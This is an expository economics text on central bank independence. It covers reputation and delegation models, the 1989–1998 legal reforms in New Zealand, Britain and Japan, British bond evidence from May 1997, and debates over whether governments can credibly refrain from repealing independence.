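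Finally, the public must be able to punish a breach, but it is made up of millions of people who are not trying to punish anyone. Wage bargainers only want accurate forecasts of inflation. A breach hurts the government only if they all raise their forecasts together, and the model does not determine by how much or for how long. Many patterns of trust and distrust are consistent with everyone behaving rationally, and Rogoff saw no good reason to expect people to settle on one of the better ones. An official announcement would not help much, since a government has a strong incentive to make false ones. Rogoff also found it implausible that a tiny breach would reduce trust as much as a huge one. He concluded that it was too early to say that reputation made legal or institutional limits unnecessary.

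### Learning a policymaker's type

In Barro and Gordon's model, people know exactly what the government wants, so they learn nothing from its behaviour. Backus and Driffill dropped this assumption in *Inflation and Reputation* (1985), borrowing a method that David Kreps and Robert Wilson had developed for firms that fight off competitors to look tough. In their model, a policymaker either will never inflate or will inflate when it benefits from doing so, and the public cannot tell which type it has. Reputation is now the probability the public assigns to having the first type. Each year of low inflation raises that probability, and a single year of high inflation cuts it to zero. The second type therefore has a reason to imitate the first, even when everyone knows when the policymaker will leave.

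*Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information* (Barro 1986) works out how such a term of office unfolds. Suppose people start out believing there is only a one-in-ten chance that the policymaker is committed, and the discount rate is 5 percent a period. If the term is long, the tempted type still keeps inflation at zero until the last few periods. It then inflates with a probability that rises each period and reaches certainty in the last one.

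In those final periods, people expect inflation of almost half the discretionary rate because the policymaker may be an impostor. A committed policymaker delivers zero inflation, and because this is lower than expected, output is below normal. This can last for several periods. Expectations do not fall as the record of zero inflation lengthens. People become more confident that the policymaker is committed, but they also know that an impostor would be more likely to inflate now, and in Barro's main version the two effects cancel exactly. He called this result puzzling.

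A trustworthy policymaker may have to cause a recession to establish a reputation. The 1984 working-paper version of *Inflation and Reputation* concluded that lowering inflation can cause a recession even if all prices adjust freely, which would help explain why output fell so much when Volcker brought inflation down. John Vickers, whose work Rogoff summarises, showed that a policymaker with a strong dislike of inflation might even push prices down for a while, because one who only pretended to share that dislike would lose too much by doing the same.

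This version best fits the contrast between Burns and Volcker. It is also the hardest to test, because its predictions depend on what people believed at first, and the model does not explain where those beliefs came from. Barro himself said he would prefer a theory that relied less on the traits of individual policymakers and more on institutions.

### Rogoff's conservative banker

If the type of policymaker matters so much, a government could choose the type deliberately. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing what economists call a conservative central banker, someone who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. Discretionary inflation in the model is λk, and the banker has a smaller λ than the government, so the inflation bias shrinks.

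A banker who cares less about output responds less flexibly to shocks. Suppose that after wages are set, something unforeseen pushes output up or down by 3 percent, with equal probability. A banker who cares about output lets inflation absorb part of a bad shock, while one who cares only about inflation lets output take all of it. In the table, the government's weight on output is fixed at 0.5 and its k at 4. The banker has the same k, but the banker's weight on output varies. The last column shows the average loss by the government's standards.

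| Banker's weight on output | Average inflation | Output after a bad shock | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the government) | 2 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −2.5 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 6.25 |

The banker with a weight of 0.2 does better than the other two. Rogoff proved that, in general, the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. An inflexible banker does more harm when shocks are larger. Goodhart thought some shocks, such as the oil price rises of 1973 and 1979 or German reunification, were so big that any central bank would have to accommodate them at least partly, and that a rule with no allowance for them would not be credible.

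The arrangement also depends on the government not overriding the banker. After wages are set, the government would again prefer more inflation than the banker will allow, so the appointment achieves nothing if the banker is too easy to override.

### Does anyone try to surprise the public?

This story does not match the experience of many central bank insiders. Alan Blinder, an economist and vice chairman of the Federal Reserve in the mid-1990s, wrote afterwards that he had never seen the temptation there. In his account, central bankers aim for normal output, which in the model means that k is zero and the inflation bias disappears.

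Bennett McCallum turned this into a theoretical objection in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995). He denies that a central bank without a binding commitment must behave in the inflationary way, because it can see that surprises do not work on average and stop attempting them. It could still respond flexibly to shocks, since that response is separate from average inflation. The worked example supports him. A banker who puts the full weight of 0.5 on output but aims only for normal output produces zero inflation on average and lets output fall by just 2 percent after a bad shock. The average loss falls to 5.5, lower than for any banker in the table. The bias comes from the k in λk, but Rogoff's remedy changes λ. Lars Svensson's later paper *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* showed that, in a simple version of the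 model, giving the bank an inflation target below the rate society wants can also remove the bias without making output less stable.

Bibow goes further and calls time inconsistency a "non-issue" in real monetary policy. He objects that the policymaker in the model is benevolent and knows everything, yet keeps "chasing the moon" by aiming for output that it knows it cannot reach. He thinks McCallum assumes the problem away instead of facing this contradiction. He also takes up Thomas Sargent's point that the end of the gold standard and of fixed exchange rates might explain why inflation rose sharply in the 1970s, but the basic model cannot explain why it fell after 1979, even though governments had not regained any such commitment.

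The historical point is strong against the basic model, because Congress had barely changed the Fed's legal protection between Burns and Volcker. It has less force against Backus and Driffill's version, in which a change of policymaker is enough to change the outcome. The charge of chasing the moon is weaker. A policymaker facing people who expect 2 percent inflation chooses 2 percent to avoid a recession, and may have no hope of a boom. The model still needs to explain why people expect 2 percent in the first place.

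Wage bargainers might expect inflation because they are unsure what the central bank wants. If the bank aims for no more than normal output, with the usual weight of 0.5 on output, but wage bargainers wrongly expect 2 percent inflation, the bank will choose about 0.67 percent and output will fall 1.33 percent below normal. A government that can remove their suspicion therefore benefits even if the bank was never tempted to push output above normal.

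Policymakers can also set output targets too high by mistake. Frederic Mishkin, an economist at Columbia University, traced American inflation to monetary policy that accommodated rising prices in pursuit of a high employment target. Policymakers who overestimate how much the economy can produce behave as if k were positive and will cause inflation, even if they do not mean to surprise anyone and do not think the theory describes them.

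Blinder's testimony also comes from inside a central bank that was already independent. If delegation works by giving control of interest rates to people who do not want a boom, it is no surprise that they report no temptation to create one. For the theory to hold, the temptation must exist somewhere in government, and Nixon's recordings show that it did. McCallum replies that if nothing binds the government, a contract between it and the central bank only relocates the problem, because the government must now resist the temptation to let the contract lapse.

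## Governments write independence into law, and economists measure the effect, from 1989

New Zealand came closest to writing such a contract. Robert Muldoon, its prime minister from 1975 to 1984, had pressed the central bank to lower interest rates in election years, and inflation reached 18.4 percent in 1980, according to the New Zealand magazine The Listener. Parliament had also told the bank at various times between 1936 and 1964 to promote production, trade, employment and social welfare along with stable prices, according to the Reserve Bank of New Zealand. In December 1989 Parliament made stable prices the bank's only goal.

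### The laws of 1989 to 1998

Under the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989*, the finance minister could not appoint a governor until they had agreed on targets for the governor's term. The minister then had to publish the agreement and lay it before Parliament. The first agreement, in 1990, set a target of 0 to 2 percent inflation by the end of 1992. The governor was personally responsible for meeting the targets and, as Wood notes, could lose the job for missing them. At least every six months, the bank also had to publish a statement of how it planned to meet the targets and how it had done so far. Debelle thinks the scheme went a fair way towards the economist Carl Walsh's theoretical incentive contract for central bankers.

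The Maastricht Treaty, which European governments signed in February 1992, set up the European Central Bank and required every country joining the common currency to make its own central bank independent. The treaty has no override clause. France and Spain soon rewrote their laws. Forder (2022), in *The fallacies of central bank independence*, argues that the treaty required independence because the European Union had no democratic body capable of supervising a common monetary policy, and because Germans would not give up the mark unless the new arrangements satisfied the Bundesbank. He also objects that the governments' promise not to "seek to influence" the central bankers, taken literally, forbids them even to offer a persuasive argument.

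Britain moved toward central bank independence in stages. In September 1992 a run on the pound forced it out of the European exchange-rate system. A month later ministers adopted an inflation target, and the Bank of England agreed to report every three months on how well policy was meeting it. The chancellor (the finance minister) still set interest rates. But from April 1994 the minutes of his monthly meetings with the governor came out after six weeks instead of thirty years. When he rejected the Bank's advice to raise rates in 1995 and 1996, the public could therefore read about the disagreement soon afterward.

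Labour won the election of 1 May 1997, and five days later the new chancellor, Gordon Brown, announced that a committee of nine would take over setting interest rates. The original nine were the governor and two deputies, two members whom the Bank appointed after consulting the chancellor, and four whom the chancellor appointed. According to the Bank of England, a Treasury observer may speak at meetings but not vote. The government also chooses the Bank's leading executives, as *Models of Central Banking* (2022) points out, so ministers have a large say in who sets rates even though they cannot set them.

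In June 1997, Japan's parliament passed a law to replace a 1942 wartime law that let the government give the Bank of Japan orders and dismiss its governor. The new law ended both powers. Government representatives may still attend meetings of the bank's policy board and ask it to postpone a vote, but the board decides whether to agree. In August 2000, they asked it to postpone an interest rate increase, but the board refused and raised rates the same day.

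### The right to overrule

Section 12 of New Zealand's 1989 Act let the government replace price stability with any other economic objective for up to twelve months. To do this, the minister advised the Governor-General, who represents the monarch, to sign an order, which the government could renew as often as it wished. The minister had to publish each order in the official gazette and lay it before Parliament, but Parliament did not have to vote on it. When an order took effect, the old targets lapsed and the minister and the bank's governor had thirty days to agree on new ones, while the bank continued to set interest rates.

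A minister might have tried to get round this by ordering the bank to hold down the currency, which the Act allowed and which tends to loosen monetary policy. But section 20 let the bank refuse such an order if the governor thought it conflicted with price stability. The minister then had to use section 12 openly or give up.

Section 19 of the British Act lets the Treasury, after consulting the governor, give the Bank directions on monetary policy by order if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. An order takes effect at once. It lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. Long recesses don't count towards the 28 days but do count towards the three months, so an order made at the start of the summer break could stay in force for much of that time without a vote. While an order is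 in force, the Bank's statutory objectives do not apply. The power is still much narrower than the Treasury's under the 1946 Act, which, as the Bank of England summarises it, allowed directions whenever the Treasury thought them necessary in the public interest.

Under section 19 of the Act, the Treasury can issue one order after another to overrule the Bank of England, but each order stays in force for its full three months only if both Houses approve it. The Act therefore does not support the claim in Tax Research UK's critical blog post *Is the Bank of England really independent* (2025) that section 19 proves the Bank's independence is a pretence because a chancellor can overrule it at any time and for as long as he likes. The post makes a better point when it notes that the Treasury itself judges whether circumstances are extreme.

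Neither government has ever used its clause, but an explicit escape clause still looks like a flaw in a commitment. Spiegel, in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* (1998), objected that the vague British wording could let the government intervene when it disagrees with the Bank, which is when guarantees of independence matter most.

One argument for having a clause anyway is that a government facing a bad enough shock will probably get its way somehow, and people know it. A clause lets the government act for a limited time and leave the statute standing, when it would otherwise pressure the governor in private, as Nixon did, or rush through a repeal. A published order is also easier to recognise than the cheating in Canzoneri's model, which can be mistaken for an honest forecasting error.

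Susanne Lohmann modelled part of this argument in 1992, and Debelle and Fischer summarise her model. Society appoints Rogoff's conservative central banker but lets the government overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. The earlier worked example shows why the size of the penalty matters. Suppose the banker puts a weight of 0.2 on output and wage bargainers expect 0.8 percent inflation. Overruling the banker would then reduce the government's loss by 0.48 in a year without a shock, and by 1.27 after a shock that pushes output down by 3 percent.

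If overruling the banker carries a penalty of 1 on the same scale, the government leaves the banker alone in the calm year but is ready to step in after the shock. The banker foresees this and allows about 1.45 percent inflation after the shock instead of 1.3, just enough that overruling isn't worth the penalty. The government never uses its power, but the threat makes the bank respond more strongly to large shocks. The banker would have to do what the government wanted every year if there were no penalty, and could ignore even a catastrophe if the penalty were large enough. A statute can create a moderate penalty by requiring that an override be made public or put to a parliamentary vote.

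Lohmann's model also makes the lack of government orders in Britain and New Zealand harder to interpret. A bank that adjusts its rates to avoid an order leaves the same record as a bank whose government never wanted to issue one.

### What British bonds did in May 1997

Brown's announcement gave economists an unusually good test because it came on a single day and Britain already issued two kinds of government bond, or gilt. Conventional gilts pay fixed sums, while payments on index-linked gilts rise with retail prices. When investors expect more inflation, they want a higher yield on conventional gilts relative to index-linked ones, so the gap between the two yields roughly measures the average inflation they expect over the life of the bonds.

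Spiegel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, estimated expected inflation from three pairs of gilts. The last trading day before the announcement was 2 May, because the markets then closed for a long weekend. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Gilts maturing in | Expected inflation, 2 May | Expected inflation, 6 May | Change, 2 to 6 May | Change, 28 April to 13 May |
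|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.60 | 3.45 | −0.15 | −0.39 |
| 2006 | 3.80 | 3.57 | −0.24 | −0.55 |
| 2016 | 3.85 | 3.51 | −0.34 | −0.60 |

The one-day fall for the 2016 pair was about ten times the standard deviation of daily changes over the preceding months. Inflation-adjusted yields moved much less.

Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day, which might have lowered expected inflation by itself. But in April Goldman Sachs had forecast a rise of at least that size and thought half a point increasingly likely, so the decision was little surprise. Labour's victory could also have lowered expected inflation, but it moved by only about 0.01 points on the day the result became clear. Because of the long weekend, though, the figures for 6 May may include some reassessment of the election. About 0.16 of the 0.60-point fall over two weeks came before the announcement.

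The euro is harder to rule out as an explanation. Joining it would have required an independent central bank, so investors may have taken the announcement as a sign that Britain would join. Some of the fall could then reflect trust in the future European Central Bank. Spiegel mentions the possibility of joining only as a reason why investors may have half expected the reform, which would make his figures underestimates. Yet Beechey (2008), in *Lowering the Anchor*, found that the fall was never reversed, even though Britain never joined.

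Beechey also corrects a simplification in Spiegel's method. The gap between the yields includes a risk premium, the extra return investors want because inflation may turn out higher than they expect. She used a statistical model of yields from 1992 to 2007 to separate this premium from expected inflation. The inflation investors priced in for several years ahead fell by about 0.35 points on the day and by nearly 0.6 points within another two days. She estimates that lower expected inflation accounts for about a third of the fall and a lower risk premium for the rest.

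Between October 1992 and the announcement, investors' expectations of inflation eight years ahead averaged 3.27 percent, and they wanted an average premium of 1.39 points on top. From then until December 2003, the averages were 2.52 percent and 0.11 points. Expected inflation had been drifting down since the first inflation target, but the premium shrank abruptly only when the Bank gained control of interest rates. Markets barely reacted when the government redefined the target in 1995 and again in June 1997. In Beechey's model, the premium also includes unrelated influences, such as pension funds' demand for index-linked gilts in the late 1990s. But that demand mostly widened the gap between the yields, so it cannot explain the fall in the premium.

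Independence evidently mattered to investors, but it is less clear that the statute did, because Parliament did not finish passing the Act for almost another year. On 6 May investors learned that a chancellor with a very large majority did not want to set interest rates, which in Backus and Driffill's terms is news about his type. But if the news had been only about Brown, it should have mattered most for short-dated gilts. The fall was largest for bonds that ran to 2016, whose holders also had to consider future chancellors.

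### Scoring the statutes

Testing whether central bank laws reduce inflation in general requires comparing many countries. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) compiled an index of legal central bank independence for 72 countries over four decades. It scores each provision of a central bank's law from 0 to 1. For example, a law scores 1 on objectives if price stability is the only or main goal and the bank has final authority in a conflict with the government. It scores 0.4 if price stability is listed with a goal that may conflict with it, such as full employment, and 0 if the law lists goals but omits price stability. The index also covers how the governor is appointed and dismissed, who makes policy, and limits on lending to the government, which carry half the total weight.

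Because practice can differ from law, the three economists also counted how often governors left office and surveyed specialists in 23 countries. In industrial countries, inflation tended to be lower where central banks had more legal independence. In developing countries, legal independence was unrelated to inflation, but inflation tended to be high where governors changed often.

Forder calls this circular, because economists who use statutes to predict inflation in rich countries and governor turnover to predict it in poor ones can confirm their theory everywhere by switching measures. That is a little unfair, since researchers need another measure where governments ignore their own laws. But turnover is a poor measure of independence. Burns chaired the Federal Reserve for eight years, and giving way to Nixon probably did not shorten his tenure. High inflation may also lead to a governor's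 removal, in which case the inflation causes the turnover.

Alesina and Summers published the most famous result in this field in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). They compared sixteen rich countries, measuring independence by the average of two earlier legal indices. Macmillan's *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*, a textbook version of their chart, gives the period as 1955 to 1988. Average inflation was about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. Alesina and Summers found little sign that independence affected growth, unemployment or inflation-adjusted interest rates. Lower inflation seemed to have no economic downside, and other economists called independence a "free lunch".

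The theory does not predict that independence lowers inflation without any drawback. If independence makes a central bank credible, the bank should be able to reduce inflation with a smaller recession. If independence means a central banker who cares less about output, output should be less stable. To look for smaller recessions, Debelle and Fischer divided the output lost in each disinflation by the fall in inflation. The table shows the output lost for each percentage point of inflation reduced, as a percentage of a year's GDP.

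| Disinflation | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1960s (US: 1969–1971) | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Mid-1970s | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 1980s | 1.8 | 3.6 |

Germany's losses were smaller only in the earliest pair of episodes. Across the industrial countries, those with more independent central banks had lost more output in recessions since the early 1960s. Inflation usually started lower in those countries, and prices tend to adjust more slowly when inflation is low, so reducing it further could mean losing more output. But the relationship remained when Debelle and Fischer allowed for starting inflation and for features of the labour market such as wage flexibility, and they had no satisfactory explanation for it.

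This fits poorly with the view that a law lowers inflation by changing what wage bargainers expect, but it is consistent with a simpler account in which independent central banks keep inflation low because they tolerate recessions. It does not contradict the British evidence, which comes from bond investors. The Bundesbank also found bond investors easier to convince than wage bargainers.

### Other reasons for low inflation

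The Congressional Research Service's review *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes that the literature has no consistent definition of independence. Japan shows the trouble with relying on statutes. Its central bank was legally one of the least independent in the world, yet the country had stable prices until the 1990s, according to the Mercatus Center summary. American inflation fell from an average of 7.2 percent in 1975–1985 to 2.5 percent in 1995–2000 without any large change in the Federal Reserve's legal protection.

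In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), Adam Posen argued that low inflation credited to central bank statutes was really due to the financial sector's opposition to inflation. Banks that have lent at fixed interest rates lose when inflation is unexpectedly high, so they have reason to oppose it. Where they have enough influence over politicians, they can secure both low inflation and a central bank that will deliver it. Posen measured this opposition with an index based on features such as whether banks may both lend and deal in securities and whether the country is a federation. Once he included the index, legal independence no longer helped to explain differences in inflation. By his account, copying the Bundesbank's statute would achieve little in a country without such a lobby.

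Posen's index is open to some of the same doubts as the indexes of legal independence, since federalism is at best an indirect sign of bankers' influence. Spiegel presents the British episode partly as an answer to Posen. Spiegel argues that bankers' dislike of inflation did not suddenly grow on 6 May 1997, so the reform itself must have moved gilts. This is a good reply to the claim that laws do nothing, but it leaves open whether British banks would have been the ones to defend the law if a later government had wanted to reverse it.

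In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron compared about sixty countries and added other possible causes of inflation, such as openness to imports, political instability, government debt and earlier experience of inflation. Openness matters because a surprise monetary expansion weakens the currency and makes imports more expensive, so a government in an open economy has less to gain from one. With these factors included, central bank independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries, while openness and the government's need for revenue explained more.

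Their result depends on the choice of controls. A country's earlier inflation may reflect its earlier central bank law, so controlling for it could hide part of the law's effect. Debelle and Fischer cite another study that added measures of union power, the government's political leaning and the size of the public sector to the legal index, and found that none of these additions mattered. With a few dozen countries and many plausible causes, researchers can easily find one combination of controls that makes the law look important and another that does not.

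Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *When Does Policy Reform Work*, suggest why an average over all countries could mislead. They divide countries by how far courts, legislatures and other institutions constrain the people in power. A ruler who faces weak constraints can sign a central bank law and ignore it. Where constraints are strong, policy was not very distorted before the reform, so a new law has little to correct. Reform should therefore make the most difference in countries with moderate constraints, and they estimate that inflation fell after reform mainly in those countries.

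They also describe a "seesaw effect", in which a government that can no longer use monetary policy to reward its supporters may reward them in another way. They find some evidence that public spending rises after effective central bank reform. If this is right, judging a reform by inflation alone can overstate how much it restrained the government.

The former communist countries support the part of the argument about weak constraints. In *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies*, Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti scored the new central bank laws of 26 of these countries. On average, the laws gave central banks more legal independence than rich countries' central banks had in the 1980s, but this independence was unrelated to inflation in the early years of liberalization. The two became related only once market reforms were extensive and sustained. Britain fits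 the argument less well. By most measures, its institutions already constrained ministers strongly, so the reform should have changed little, but gilt investors reacted sharply. Perhaps general measures of constraints don't capture how easily a majority government could have set interest rates for its own benefit.

### Following countries through their reforms

Most of the early studies gave each country one score and compared averages over decades, so they could not show what happened when a country changed its law. Later datasets allow researchers to study those changes. Garriga (2016) applied the criteria of the 1992 index to 182 countries from 1970 to 2012. Romelli's *The political economy of reforms in Central Bank design* (2022) introduced a more detailed index for 154 countries from 1972 to 2017 and dated the individual reforms, most of which increased independence.

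In *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026), the Banque de France economist Vansteenberghe uses an extended version of Romelli's index to test whether inflation becomes steadier after reform. He studies each country's first large increase in legal independence, a total of 89 reforms between 1968 and 2023. He divides the years around each reform into five-year blocks and compares the change in inflation's variability with the change in countries that had not yet reformed. Reforming countries started with higher inflation, 12.8 percent on average against 8.8, and very high inflation tends to come down anyway, so he adjusts for each country's starting level.

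He finds no detectable change in the first five years after a reform. In years five to nine, the standard deviation of inflation, a measure of how widely it swings, is about a quarter lower than it would otherwise have been. The estimate is similar in seven variants of the calculation. By years ten to fourteen, the gap has narrowed to about 16 percent and could be due to chance. Roughly a third of the drop in years five to nine comes from lower inflation itself, since inflation tends to swing less when it is low. The result is therefore mainly evidence that independence steadies inflation, and weaker evidence that it lowers inflation.

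Comparing a country with its own past rules out explanations that stay constant over time, such as a permanently strong bankers' lobby or a lasting national memory of hyperinflation. Vansteenberghe also finds no unusual movement in inflation in the years before the reforms, so it does not seem to have been settling down already. Both points make this evidence stronger than a chart of sixteen averages.

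However, it does not isolate the statute's effect. A new political majority may pass a central bank law and then spend several years balancing the budget or opening the economy, which would also steady inflation after a delay. The five-year lag is equally consistent with this and with a central bank slowly earning trust. The index records the text of the law, and Vansteenberghe stresses that governments do not adopt reforms at random.

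Ed Balls, who had advised Brown on the Bank of England reform, and his co-authors repeated the older studies with twenty more years of data and found that independence in setting interest rates still went with lower inflation. But inflation targets spread over the same years, and China's entry into world trade held down prices. In 2017 Debelle also thought independence deserved part of the credit, but he admitted that for rich countries this rested mostly on assertion, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

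The statistics make it hard to argue that central bank laws never matter, and the gilt market's reaction makes it harder. But the statistics don't show how much a law achieves without political support, because every law in the data had majority support when it passed. Cases in which that majority later disappeared but the law remained could separate the law's effect from the effect of political support.

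## Why legislatures that could repeal independence rarely do: the debate of 1992–2003

The majority that passes a central bank law can usually also repeal it. Bennett McCallum raised this as an objection to the standard case for independence in 1995, and economists and political scientists argued for years afterwards about what stops legislatures from revoking that independence.

### The temptation moves

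McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* first denies that an unbound central bank must inflate. Its objection to delegation then assumes, for the sake of argument, that the temptation is real. A government gives a central banker control of interest rates, perhaps under a contract that penalises inflation. Once wage bargainers have settled, the banker has no reason to cause surprise inflation, but the government still does. Because the government wrote the contract, it can waive the penalty, change the terms or replace the banker, and the bargainers know this when they settle. McCallum therefore treats the government and its bank as one body. If nothing binds that body, delegation does not remove the motive to inflate, and contracts "merely relocate it".

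In the worked example from the earlier models, the government wants output 4 percent above normal and cares half as much about output as about inflation. If people trust the banker to deliver zero inflation, the government can cut its loss from 4 to 2.67 by taking back control of interest rates for a year. Delegation leaves that gain of 1.33 unchanged. In *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, written while he was governor of the Bank of England, King (2004) saw this as part of a general difficulty with collective decisions, because the people who make them cannot bind their successors to a monetary contract.

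McCallum (2010), in *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, defended independent central banks on the ground that easier policy raises output within two or three months but inflation only after a year or two, which calls for a patient policymaker. This does not explain why an impatient government would let the arrangement last.

Jensen (1997) formalized the objection in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*. Earlier models of delegation had assumed that the government does not replace the banker it appoints. Jensen let it do so after people have set their wages. If the government loses nothing by replacing the banker, delegation does nothing for credibility. If it suffers a loss, which Jensen assumes grows with the square of the change, delegation improves matters when nobody trusts the government, but the loss makes a promise of the best policy harder to keep.

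A version of the worked example gives the same result. In this version, the banker would deliver zero inflation, and a government that overrides the banker to produce inflation of π incurs an extra loss of ½π². As in Barro and Gordon's model of reputation, one breach leads to one year of distrust.

| | Overriding is free | Overriding has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation when nobody trusts the promise | 2 | 1 |
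| Government's loss in that case | 6 | 5 |
| Gain from breaking a trusted promise | 1.33 | 0.8 |
| Loss from distrust the next year | 2 | 1 |
| Weight on next year needed to keep the promise | 0.67 | 0.8 |

The difficulty of an override cuts the government's temptation to break its word by 40 percent, but it also halves the punishment, because a year without trust is no longer so bad. The government therefore has to care more about next year to keep its word. Making an override even harder would bring inflation in a year without trust closer to zero, but it would reach zero only if an override were impossible.

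Florin Bilbiie's *The Time Inconsistency of Delegation-Based Time Inconsistency Solutions in Monetary Policy* also concludes that the cost of reappointment solves the problem only for a government infinitely averse to changing the bank's contract. Driffill and Rotondi disagree in *Delegation of Monetary Policy*, finding that more economies can sustain zero inflation under delegation with such costs than without delegation.

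In the worked example, at least, only an infinite cost would prevent every override, because the squared term makes the cost of a very small one negligible. Repealing a statute is different, since a minister who wants half a point of extra inflation faces much the same fight in parliament as one who wants five points. Jensen's assumption seems to better describe slow erosion, in which a government fills each vacancy with someone slightly more compliant and no single appointment matters enough for opponents to contest it.

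### A fixed revocation cost

The result changes if the cost of repeal is fixed. This revocation cost, c, is measured on the same scale as the government's other losses. The banker always delivers zero inflation, whatever people expect. The numbers that follow are illustrative and are not estimates for any country.

If people expect zero inflation, the government gains 1.33 by overriding the banker, as before, and then has to pay c.

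Now suppose people expect 2 percent. The banker still delivers zero, and the resulting recession raises the government's loss to 9. Overriding the banker to produce the expected 2 percent brings the loss down to 6, a gain of 3. In general, with expected inflation written as πe, the gain from overriding is

(4 + πe)² / 12

If c is below 1.33, the government overrides the banker whatever people expect, so people expect 2 percent inflation and get it. If c is above 3, the government never overrides the banker, and people expect zero inflation. If c is between 1.33 and 3, whichever people expect, repeal or no repeal, is what happens. If they expect the law to stand, they set their wages for zero inflation, and the government then has too little to gain from repeal. If they expect repeal, they set wages for 2 percent, and the prospect of a recession makes repeal worthwhile.

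People who are unsure about repeal will expect something in between. The next table shows how likely they must think repeal is before their expectations cause it.

| Revocation cost | Expected inflation above which the government repeals | Probability of repeal that produces this expectation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.24 percent | 17 percent |
| 2.0 | 0.90 percent | 55 percent |
| 2.5 | 1.48 percent | 81 percent |

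When the revocation cost is low, a fairly modest suspicion that the law will be repealed is enough to bring about its repeal, but when the cost is high, most people would have to expect repeal. A government that grants independence and then repeals it also ends up worse off than if it had never tried. With c at 2, its total loss is 8, compared with 6 if it had kept control of interest rates from the start.

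Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, had already found several self-fulfilling outcomes in a model of fixed exchange rates. A government pegs its currency and suffers a fixed political penalty if it devalues. When workers expect a devaluation, they win higher wages, which raises unemployment at the existing exchange rate and so gives the government more reason to devalue. In one numerical example, the same penalty is compatible with average expected depreciation of 0.39, 3.0 or 4.4 percent a period. The arrangement works better than an unalterable peg at 0.39 percent, but much worse at either of the higher rates.

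A central bank law is probably less fragile than a currency peg. Traders can attack a peg in an afternoon, while most wage bargainers revise their expectations about once a year, which gives a government time to reassure them. But Obstfeld's warning applies to both. Even a well-chosen political penalty for breaking the commitment does not guarantee the good outcome, because the penalty cannot determine what people expect.

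Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model offers an answer to the objection McCallum later made. Her banker gives way after a large shock, just enough to avoid being overruled. In the earlier example of that model, a penalty of 1 was enough to protect a banker who cared a little about output. It would not protect one who insists on zero inflation every year, because the government gains at least 1.33 by overriding that banker. Hayo and Hefeker (2001), in *Do We Really Need Central Bank Independence?*, conclude from her model that two central banks with similar statutes may behave very differently if their governments face different penalties for overruling them. An index that scores only the text of the law will therefore miss part of what determines how the banks behave.

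### Slow repeal

Surprise inflation works only if people have no time to adjust. *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (2001), Paolo Giordani and Giancarlo Spagnolo's reply to McCallum, points to institutions that delay or prevent renegotiation of the bank's position, or reduce what a government could gain from it. Their example is the European Central Bank.

Suppose wage contracts last a year and repeal takes two. By the time the government controls interest rates, everyone has signed new contracts with the repeal in mind and expects 2 percent inflation. The government's yearly loss is then 6, compared with 4 under the banker. An immediate repeal would have reduced its loss by 1.33, but the delayed one increases it by 2, even before counting any political damage. Kydland and Prescott wanted changes in monetary rules to take effect after two years for the same reason. Even Hayo and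 Hefeker, who doubt that stable prices require independence, think the time it takes to change a central bank law leaves little chance of a surprise.

How well a central bank's independence is protected depends on the procedure for revoking it. Revising the ECB's treaty would take long enough for every wage contract in Europe to expire. A British government could pass a short Act within days if the House of Lords agreed, and the Lords can delay most bills for only about a year. The Treasury's emergency order would take effect at once.

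Delay also helps lenders less. The holder of a twenty-year fixed-rate bond is still exposed to inflation long after a two-year repeal is complete. The holder can sell, but only at a price that already reflects the repeal, so somebody takes the loss and the government owes less in real terms. A government with a lot of long-term debt might find even a slow repeal worthwhile.

### People whose consent a government needs

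Repeal is slow in many countries because more than one body must agree to it. Moser (1999), in *Checks and balances, and the supply of central bank independence*, argued that independence is credible where at least two bodies with different interests must consent to a change in the law. Among rich countries, he found that central banks had more legal independence where such checks were strong, and that independence was more closely linked to low inflation in those countries.

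The worked example shows why the interests have to differ. Suppose the government needs a coalition partner's votes to override the banker. The partner gives output the same weight but wants it only at its normal level. When people expect zero inflation, the partner already has what it wants and refuses to override. When they expect 2 percent, the partner would accept some inflation to soften the recession, but at most 1.33 percent. People can work this out and lower their forecast to 1.33 percent, but then the partner would accept at most 0.89 percent. The same reasoning continues down to zero, the only forecast that can turn out right.

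Such a partner therefore rules out the outcome in which distrust leads to repeal, even if the revocation cost is small. A partner who shared the government's output goals would vote for repeal.

In *The limits of delegation* (2003), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage ask when veto players make policy credible and when they merely make it hard to change. A finance minister who sets interest rates does not need a vote in parliament for each decision, so checks on legislation do little to restrain surprise inflation. These checks matter once the government has delegated interest rate decisions to a central bank, because overruling the bank may then require a new law. Veto players who are far apart politically should find it harder to agree on one.

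Keefer and Stasavage tested this with data on rich and poor countries from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, combining the 1992 index of central bank laws with a count of each country's veto players. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in countries with several veto players, but not reliably in those with few. Governments with more veto players were also less likely to replace the central bank's governor for political reasons, and the effect was stronger when the veto players disagreed more.

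This helps explain why Cukierman and colleagues found no link between legal independence and inflation in developing countries. Belarus is an extreme case. Its central bank was highly independent on paper, but Hayo and Hefeker recount that when the government came to dislike the bank's policy, the bank's president went to jail and the finance minister took over the post.

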